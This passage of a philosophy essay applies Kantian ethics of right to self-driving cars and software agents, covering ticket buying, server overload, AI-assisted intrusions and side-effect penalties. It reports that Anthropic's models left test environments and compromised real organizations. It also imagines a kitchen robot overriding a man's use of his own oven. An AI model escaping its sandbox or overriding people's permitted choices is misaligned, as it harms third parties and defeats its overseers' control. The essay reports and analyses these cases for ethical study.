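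Schmidt denies that this reasoning excuses someone who lets a child drown, even though saving her is also a wide duty. Nothing speaks against saving the child, whereas turning the car would kill somebody. Schmidt also argues that the number of people ahead doesn't matter, because human dignity has no price and cannot be added up. If five people are in distress fifty miles north of a yacht and ten are fifty miles south, she thinks a Kantian may go to either group. She also cites a German legal discussion of someone who could save fifty train passengers by an act that would kill three track workers. The prevailing opinion in German law is that saving the larger number does not justify the act.

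Schmidt and Wright disagree about whether a driver who stays on course kills the five. Schmidt says that a careful motorist does not kill, in any morally relevant sense, a boy who suddenly rides out in front of her, because she could not have avoided him. In Schmidt's view, the trolley driver similarly has no permissible way of avoiding the five. But this assumes that the trolley driver may not turn, and Wright thinks the law has yet to settle that. It also assumes that we can tell turning from doing nothing. A trolley stays on its track unless someone pulls a switch, but a self-driving car steers continuously, and on a bend it has to turn to stay in its lane. It is then hard to say which course would kill people and which would merely let them die.

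Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed twenty rules for such cases. York University's *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarizes several of them, including a ban on distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

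Kantians can explain this last rule quite well. When passengers take a car onto the road, they impose a risk on a man waiting at a bus stop, who imposes none on them. If the car swerved into him to save them, it would make him bear a danger they had brought onto the road. Eggert asks whether the law should let cars favour their owners, since a person need not give up her own life to save five strangers, but a state must value all its citizens' lives equally. The German rule forbids cars to favour their owners at the expense of the man at the bus stop. It is less clear how the rule applies to a cyclist, who takes part in traffic but endangers hardly anyone, or to a baby in the back seat.

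The commission's rules are recommendations, not law. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet had adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, and the commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The act makes protecting human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal features, but it leaves out the rule about uninvolved people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

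On Wright's account this omission is serious because it leaves carmakers to settle a question between other people that only a public authority may settle. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, with the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But programmers will have to decide this where the law does not.

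### Constrained but not accountable

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, agrees that a machine can follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent, but chooses a different principle, the Formula of Universal Law. A child can copy her parents' honesty before she understands why honesty matters, and an AI system could similarly test its maxims without acting from duty. Sanwoolu would consider such a system morally constrained but not morally accountable. If a sniffer dog misses a bomb, the results may be terrible, but nobody thinks the dog has acted immorally.

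Critics of Kant object that the formula can test a maxim but does not determine which facts the maxim should include. Suppose someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Whether she may break the promise depends on whether her maxim mentions the duress, and human beings need practical judgment to see that it should. Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of this judgment because they interpret each word in light of the others. For example, they can distinguish "lies" in "speak no lies" from "lies" in "he lies down". But recognizing which facts matter morally is a different task from working out what a word means, although language models can often do both.

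Sanwoolu tested Google's Gemini with the case of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini replied that Harry had acted unethically, because resources would run out if everyone used inefficient appliances. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, its answer was more lenient towards using the oven once while working towards a more sustainable option. Sanwoolu points out that Gemini argued from consequences, which a Kantian would not do, and that nobody had trained it to apply the formula. She proposes training systems on examples of how Kantian agents behave.

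Harry's bread also shows why Wright puts duties of right first. Harry wrongs nobody by using his own oven. If a kitchen robot accepted Gemini's first answer and refused to let him switch the oven on, it would take over a decision that was his to make. Even a correct test of maxims would not determine what the robot may enforce against Harry. Sanwoolu's and Wright's proposals are more similar in dilemmas where every available maxim fails. Sanwoolu suggests that designers might have the system defer to an authoritative source, which for Wright would be public law.

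### Lawful disrespect

A machine can obey the law and still treat people badly. Suppose a robot in a care home washes and feeds an old man on schedule, does only what he has agreed to, and calls him "good boy" whenever he finishes his soup. If the law allows this, the robot meets Wright's standard, but many people would think the home was failing to respect him.

Wright can reply that a moral machine must first be rightful, but can also be more than that. Once the robot respects the man's rights, its makers can also teach it to speak to him as an adult, and *Humanity Compatible* takes respect for humanity as a further aim for AI. But the makers must not let the robot enforce their own ideal of respect against him. If it refused him a glass of whisky on the grounds that drinking was beneath his dignity, it would treat him worse than it does by calling him "good boy".

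This reply works less well when the law itself is disrespectful. Wright holds that the priority of right does not extend to laws that clearly violate people's equality, such as laws that establish castes. A rightful machine would ignore them, while a machine built only to minimize legal liability would obey. But either the machine or its designers would need a good deal of moral judgment to recognize such laws, and part of the appeal of duties of right was that machines could meet them with less.

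Eggert argues that delegation can also be a distinct wrong. She thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who are capable of wanting to do right. We would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even if he gave the same sentences as everyone else. This is hard to explain in terms of right alone, because the outward conduct is the same. Kantians could say that a court exercises the citizens' shared authority, and that a defendant may demand that someone who shares in it decide his case. That would support giving defendants a legal right to a human judge, but not giving the woman at the gate a legal right to a human courier. Eggert also thinks that some decisions require more moral understanding than others, and she sees no reason to keep machines from sorting the recycling.

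## Sorting the side effects of software agents

A software agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It can affect thousands of people its user has never heard of, for example by booking the seats they wanted, slowing the websites they rely on or filling their inboxes. The Kantian tests can help sort these effects, but the order in which we apply them matters.

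### Four questions in order

The following procedure is a synthesis of the tests in the earlier sections. None of the philosophers who proposed those tests has combined them in this way, and some would object to parts of it. For each third party whom an agent affects, we ask:

1. Does the agent use or impair something that belongs to her without her permission?
2. Does it get its way by deceiving or coercing her?
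3. If it impairs something of hers only as a side effect, is the risk or burden more than everyone could impose on everyone?
4. Has the law settled the matter, by giving her a further right or by fixing how much she must put up with?

If the first two answers are no, the agent has only changed her circumstances, and she has no complaint unless the law has given her one. If the agent uses what is hers, or deceives or coerces her, she has a complaint even if she ends up no worse off. If the agent impairs something of hers as a side effect, whether she has a complaint depends on the answer to the third question. Where people could reasonably have set the limit in several places, it also depends on the answer to the fourth.

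The third question comes after the first because it concerns only effects on what people have a right to, which excludes lost trade. The law comes last because some wrongs do not depend on it. But the law also affects the answer to the first question, since we usually need it to determine whether a carton of milk or an email account belongs to someone. The procedure therefore has the same circularity that Valentini found in Ripstein's theory.

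Any complaint is against the people who built or ran the agent, because a program owes nobody anything. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, suggest that designers might think of a system as they would a clock, which has no duties but ought to show the right time. Likewise, a robot ought to be such that it doesn't block people's paths, and other systems such that they don't coerce or deceive anyone. These norms resemble the first two questions. But they also treat a recommender system as coercive if it offers no meaningful alternatives and no way to opt out. On Ripstein's account, someone who offers few options coerces nobody, as long as the options are his to offer.

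### Buying the last seat

Suppose a software agent buys the last seat on a train two seconds before a woman tries to book it to visit her mother. The seat belonged to the railway, which was willing to sell it, and the agent did not lie to the woman or threaten her. It changed her circumstances but did not wrong her, however fast it acted. Nor does an agent wrong a rival shop by tracking its prices and undercutting them within a minute, since the shop never had a right to its customers.

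The tests give different results even in this easy case. If the agent knew of the woman's plan, the two plans would conflict under Kim and colleagues' formula. Anyone who judged side effects by how many plans they upset would also say the plans conflict.

Deception changes whether taking a rival's customers wrongs the rival. An agent could take a rival hotel's customers by filling the hotel's booking calendar with reservations the agent means to cancel. The hotel might lose exactly as much as it would from a price cut, but the agent has tied up the hotel's rooms by lying.

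If the railway sells one ticket per person and the agent opens forty accounts under invented names, it is harder to say who can complain. The agent deceives the railway, but it doesn't deceive the woman or take seats that were hers. Even if the limit existed for her benefit, that alone doesn't give her a right that others keep to it. Lawmakers could give her such a right, but the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 in the United States didn't give one to concertgoers. The act protects them by forbidding people to get round limits on buying tickets for concerts and similar events, but Congress left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states, so disappointed fans have no claim of their own under it.

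### Slowing someone else's service

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another firm's service because its owner configured it badly. The owner only wants to know the prices, so the damage is a side effect.

Suppose the service belongs to an airline. By publishing its fares, the airline lets people look at them, much as a shop lets people walk in, but it does not let anyone send so many requests that the pages stop loading. The agent therefore impairs the airline's servers, and we have to ask whether everyone could do the same. If the servers can answer 1,000 requests a second and 10,000 customers run such agents, each agent's equal share is one request every ten seconds. An agent that sends 200 requests a second uses the share of 2,000 agents.

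A federal court in California reasoned similarly in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran a site that compared auctions, and its software sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. These requests made up less than 2% of the load on eBay's servers, but the court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because others would copy it if it were allowed to continue, and their combined requests might prevent customers from using eBay.

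In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), however, a former employee had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff, although the company had told him to stop. California's supreme court held by four votes to three that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because they worked as well as before. Anyone who thinks that the stranger's nap wrongs the owner of the bed will find the decision hard to accept. The law here differs from the answer to the first question. A Kantian could defend the decision by arguing that a company that connects its staff to public email permits strangers to write to them, but Intel had withdrawn that permission from Hamidi.

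Unlike the airline, its other customers don't own the servers, so the agent has only changed their circumstances. Someone who missed a cheap fare because the page would not load can complain to the airline if it promised her a working site. But if a similar agent slowed a hospital's prescription system and a patient got her insulin too late, the agent would have impaired her body. A Kantian who thinks the steel factory had a claim for the metal in its furnace should say that this patient has a complaint of her own.

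### Entering without doing damage

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that it had got into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days without success, and its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had also reached contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights.

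The case resembles the nap, since someone entered without breaking anything. But Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems and pays them for the flaws they find, so whether Cathedral wronged Anthropic depends on what the invitation covered. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's rules allows testers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. They must avoid looking at data and must report any they see by accident.

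Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Inc. Russia. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral is like a plumber whom an owner lets in to find a leak and who also reads the letters on the desk. Industry practice would not excuse the plumber, because the owner's permission is what counts. Industry practice might still help to interpret a permission that uses a vague term like "minimally required".

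Anthropic also reserves the right to decide whether a tester has acted in good faith. An owner may decide whom to let in, but an accusation that somebody has exceeded the owner's terms is a dispute between two parties. Kantians argue that neither party may settle such a dispute for both, so if the two companies cannot agree, they need a court.

Anthropic could give permission to use only what it owned. If the agents ran on servers that belonged to the makers of the business software, Anthropic's permission did not cover that use. Cathedral told those companies about the flaws afterwards, but this did not replace asking for their permission first.

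It is less clear whether Cathedral wronged Anthropic's employees. It did not touch their bodies or their property, and it is doubtful whether information about a person's salary is among her means, much as it is doubtful whether a man uses a stranger's body by sketching her in the park. The second question does not help either, since nobody lied to the employees. In practice the law has to settle the matter, and many legal systems give people rights over information about themselves. A theory based only on damage would imply that almost nothing was wrong here, but most people would mind if a stranger read their messages.

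In other cases, nobody had given permission. The Record reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its models left their test environments and compromised real organizations, which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped with the tests, for leaving the machines running Claude connected to the internet. The testers did not mean to enter anyone's systems, so the complaint against them is that they carelessly exposed strangers to a risk that nobody could allow every software tester to impose.

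### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger showed 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

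The numbers come from a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard, with 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. So maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with the dashboard and found only part of the criticism justified. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, on either count, reports have arrived much faster than fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 more findings and 15 more fixes since early September.

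A report does not obviously use or impair anything that belongs to the maintainer. The flaw was already in her software, and telling someone about a hole in her roof does not wrong her. She can also leave the report unread. If so many reports arrived that she could no longer find her other mail, they would impair her inbox, as the price-monitoring agent impaired the airline's servers. Short of that, she seems to have no complaint under the first question.

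Someone who asks about mere use may answer differently. Of the reports on the dashboard, 3,225 went to maintainers without being checked by an outside security firm. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives, so the maintainers have to check them. VulnCheck gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had assessed 25 of 34 reports and decided that 19 of those 25 did not describe vulnerabilities. On Kleingeld's account, a company would use volunteers merely as a means if it relied on them to sort its findings without making this conditional on their consent.

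The curl developers did consent, however. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one of them had applied to have Anthropic's scanner examine the program. Other maintainers have also asked for unchecked reports. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* that some maintainers instead asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write fixes. If the company had kept sending those maintainers unchecked reports at the same rate, they would have had a better complaint than curl's developers.

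The deadline raises a more serious problem. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim from January 2027 to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. The previous limit was 90 days. Publishing an unfixed flaw may give attackers what they need to break into users' computers. Users never agreed to that risk, and a finder who publishes can foresee it. So the third question applies to users, even if it does not apply to the maintainer.

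Users might all accept a general rule that finders publish flaws after a fixed time, because without it a maintainer could leave a flaw unfixed for years while criminals exploited it. But this argument assumes that the deadline makes maintainers fix flaws sooner. If a volunteer already spends every evening on repairs, a deadline cannot speed her up, and publishing the flaw only tells attackers where to look. Whether publication would wrong her users also helps to decide whether the deadline coerces her. If it would, the finder is threatening to do something he has no right to do unless she works faster. If he may publish anyway, he is only telling her when he will do so.

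Anthropic commits to limiting its reports to what maintainers can absorb, and to seeking agreement on a pace before sending large numbers to one project. It may also extend a deadline by 14 days if a maintainer is making progress. This is close to what the third question requires, but a limit that everyone could observe has to account for other senders. Suppose ten AI companies each send a volunteer two reports a week, and each report takes her three hours to check. Each company's reports would take only six hours, but she would need sixty hours a week to check them all. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. This may help maintainers check more reports, but a volunteer who agreed to look after a small program in her spare time may not have agreed to supervise an automated repair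 service.

### Penalties on change

Engineers have approached side effects differently. They worried that a robot told to carry a box across a room would knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid the vase. Since designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, researchers tried to make robots avoid unnecessary changes in general.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed a penalty for putting possible states of the world out of reach:

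d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state the robot has brought about, and s′ is the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot could get from s to another state x. It is 0 if the robot cannot reach x and 1 if it can do so without delay. Breaking a vase is penalized because the robot can no longer reach any state with an unbroken vase.

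In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner and colleagues instead gave the robot some extra goals and penalized any change in how well it could achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The first term is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could achieve the i-th extra goal after the action, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the formula counts gains as well as losses, it also discourages the robot from acquiring power it does not need.

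We can apply this second formula to the milk example. A robot receives a reward of 1 for getting milk for its owner's pancakes. It has two extra goals, that the neighbour has milk for her breakfast and that its owner keeps his £2. Only one carton is within reach. The robot pours the milk straight into the batter, so nobody can give it back. Payments can't be reversed either. Let λ be 0.25.

| What the robot does | Neighbour's breakfast | Owner's £2 | Penalty sum | Final reward |
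|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the last carton in the shop | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Takes the carton from her fridge and pays her | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Takes it while she is away for a week and pays her | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Takes it while she is away and pays nothing | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fair purchase and the theft get the same score. Theft from a neighbour who is away scores better than the purchase, and scores best if the robot leaves no money.

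Relative reachability does not distinguish the first two cases either. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the neighbour has milk and whether the owner has his £2. If the robot waits, it can still reach all four. After the purchase or the paid theft it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4 in both cases.

A designer could add the goal that everything in the neighbour's fridge stays where she put it. This would penalize theft, but only because the designer has already decided that the robot should respect what is in her fridge and need not preserve what is on the shelf. Krakovna and Turner's measures are useful for their intended purpose, which is to prevent damage that nobody had thought of. They were not meant to identify who has a complaint, and they are much less useful for cases like Cathedral's, because an agent that only reads other people's messages changes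 almost nothing.

Later researchers have tried to look beyond the robot's own options. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and Turner and colleagues applied their own method to SafeLife, a much more complex game. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made an agent's reward depend partly on what others could still achieve after it had acted. This is closer to the Kantian concern with other people's agency. But the neighbour can achieve less after a fair purchase too, so the designer still has to specify which of her losses matter.

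For agents built on language models, the nearest successors are checks before consequential actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a system called SABER, which distinguishes harmless steps from actions that change something outside the agent, and verifies the latter before the agent takes them. This gives somebody a chance to stop a bad action, but the person or program that checks it still has to know what makes it bad, since a purchase and a theft both change something outside the agent.

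### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their models in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect other people. It also lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf as a standard of good professional conduct. This covers much of the first two questions.

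For less clear cases, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh costs and benefits, including how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how directly Claude would cause it. Kantians would not weigh all of these against each other. On their view, an agent that undercuts ten thousand small shops does more harm than one that copies a single stranger's private letters, but only the stranger has a complaint. Claude might well reach the same verdict, because Anthropic also asks it to consider privacy, property rights and the rule of law. But Claude would weigh these against other considerations, so a large enough benefit might outweigh what the stranger is owed.

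Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for harms it causes directly than for harms that come about through someone else's free choice. It gives the example of a locksmith who breaks into a house, who is more culpable than one whose pupil does so. This is close to the distinction between committing a wrong and giving someone an occasion for it. Anthropic also sets a higher standard for what Claude does without instructions than for what it does on request. This second distinction makes sense for dividing blame between Claude and its user, but it makes no difference to a third party, whose server is just as slow whether or not the user asked for 200 requests a second.

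OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the corresponding document for its models, has since 2025 included a rule about controlling side effects. OpenAI asks the model to consider possible harm to the user, other people and the world, and to put avoiding harmful side effects above finishing the task. If the model took "harmful" to cover every loss, it could never buy the last seat on a train. The suggested precautions, which include making backups, preferring reversible actions and checking with the user, mostly protect the user. The user can agree to spend more money or risk losing a file, but cannot agree on behalf of a third party such as an airline. OpenAI separately forbids its models to take illegal actions, which protects third parties more wherever the law has settled what belongs to them.

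### Notice and a way to complain

A woman whose bed a stranger has slept in has a complaint even if she never finds out, but she cannot act on a wrong she doesn't know about. People wronged by a software agent are often in her position. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers, about systems that act for users. Thirty of the documents gave clear information about effects on third parties, and another 15 gave some. But only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an effect, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge it. That one was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a working agent.

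The study is limited because one person did the coding and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail. A company may also have a complaints procedure that it does not describe in public, though this is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an agent has cancelled her booking. Shi and DiFranzo did not count how many documents provided for notice, but they observe that documents that acknowledged effects on third parties rarely set out any procedure for them. They suggest that an affected third party may need to know only what the agent did to her, on whose authority, which organization is responsible and how to get it corrected.

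It would be absurd to give this information to everyone an agent affects. The woman who missed the last seat doesn't need a letter explaining who bought it, and sending one would invade the buyer's privacy. The first two questions suggest a narrower duty to notify people when an agent has used or impaired something of theirs, or has deceived or coerced them. One of the organizations whose systems Claude entered during testing still hadn't heard from Anthropic when the company published its account. On this view, Anthropic owed the organization that information, even though the organization had noticed no trouble from the intrusion.

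Sometimes the victim knows what happened but cannot tell who did it. The owner of an overwhelmed service sees the requests, and the company that hosts the agent's language model sees which account is using the model, but neither can link the requests to the account. Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual product name, on a page that the agent will read. An authorized body then asks the model company to search its logs for the phrase within a short period. In their experiments, this detected ordinary agents almost perfectly, and a version based on the page's content instead of its exact words also worked against agents whose owners tried to hide. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the language model on their own computers. It also does not show whether the owner has done anything wrong, so the authorized body would need a separate test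 for that before asking for the owner's name. Otherwise a shop could use the method to identify a rival that had merely undercut it.

### Many small changes

The questions so far apply to one agent at a time. If 10,000 agents each send an airline one request a second, no single agent slows the service noticeably, but together they send ten times as many requests as it can answer. The third question, what would happen if everyone did the same, handles this fairly well because it requires each owner to keep to a limit that all of them could follow. The airline can also set the limit itself, because it owns the servers.

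The problem is different when agents affect only people's circumstances. Suppose 300 people in a town are looking for a flat and there are 100 to let. If all of them search by hand, each has a one in three chance. Now 60 of them get agents that apply within seconds of a flat being advertised, and each agent secures a flat. The other 240 people compete for the remaining 40 flats, so their chance falls to one in six. If everyone then gets an agent, each person's chance is one in three again, but they all have to pay for agents.

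None of the 60 has wronged anybody. The flats belonged to the landlords, who were free to choose their tenants, and nobody used deception or force. The third question does not apply, because a person's means do not include a chance of getting somebody else's flat.

Prices can create a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Each seller may set its own price, and no customer has a right to a low one. Competition law usually targets agreements between sellers, and the programs had made no agreement.

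Sahlgren and Laitinen argue that people can no longer choose autonomously if their options are narrow enough, and that designers should consider such broad effects as well as direct violations. They seem right about what people need to lead their own lives. But this doesn't settle what the designer of a flat-hunting agent should do, since his agent alone makes almost no difference and his customers would switch to another.

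A Kantian can reply that the people left without flats have a complaint against the state, like the beekeeper whose neighbours surrounded her with farms. If every flat goes to someone with an agent, a person without an agent may need somebody else's permission to be anywhere, and lawmakers must prevent private choices from having that result. They could require landlords to draw lots among everyone who applies within a week, so that applying faster would give no advantage. An agent that evaded this law would wrong the other applicants, although the same conduct wronged nobody before the law existed.

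This answer is strongest for housing, food and whatever else people need to take part in making the law. It gives much weaker support to people who can no longer get concert tickets, or a second-hand bicycle because agents have bought every one in town. Lawmakers may consider these people's interests when they regulate markets, but on most Kantian accounts they don't have to. If thousands of fair purchases noticeably narrowed someone's life, she might then have nobody to complain to, and would have to persuade her fellow citizens to change the rules.
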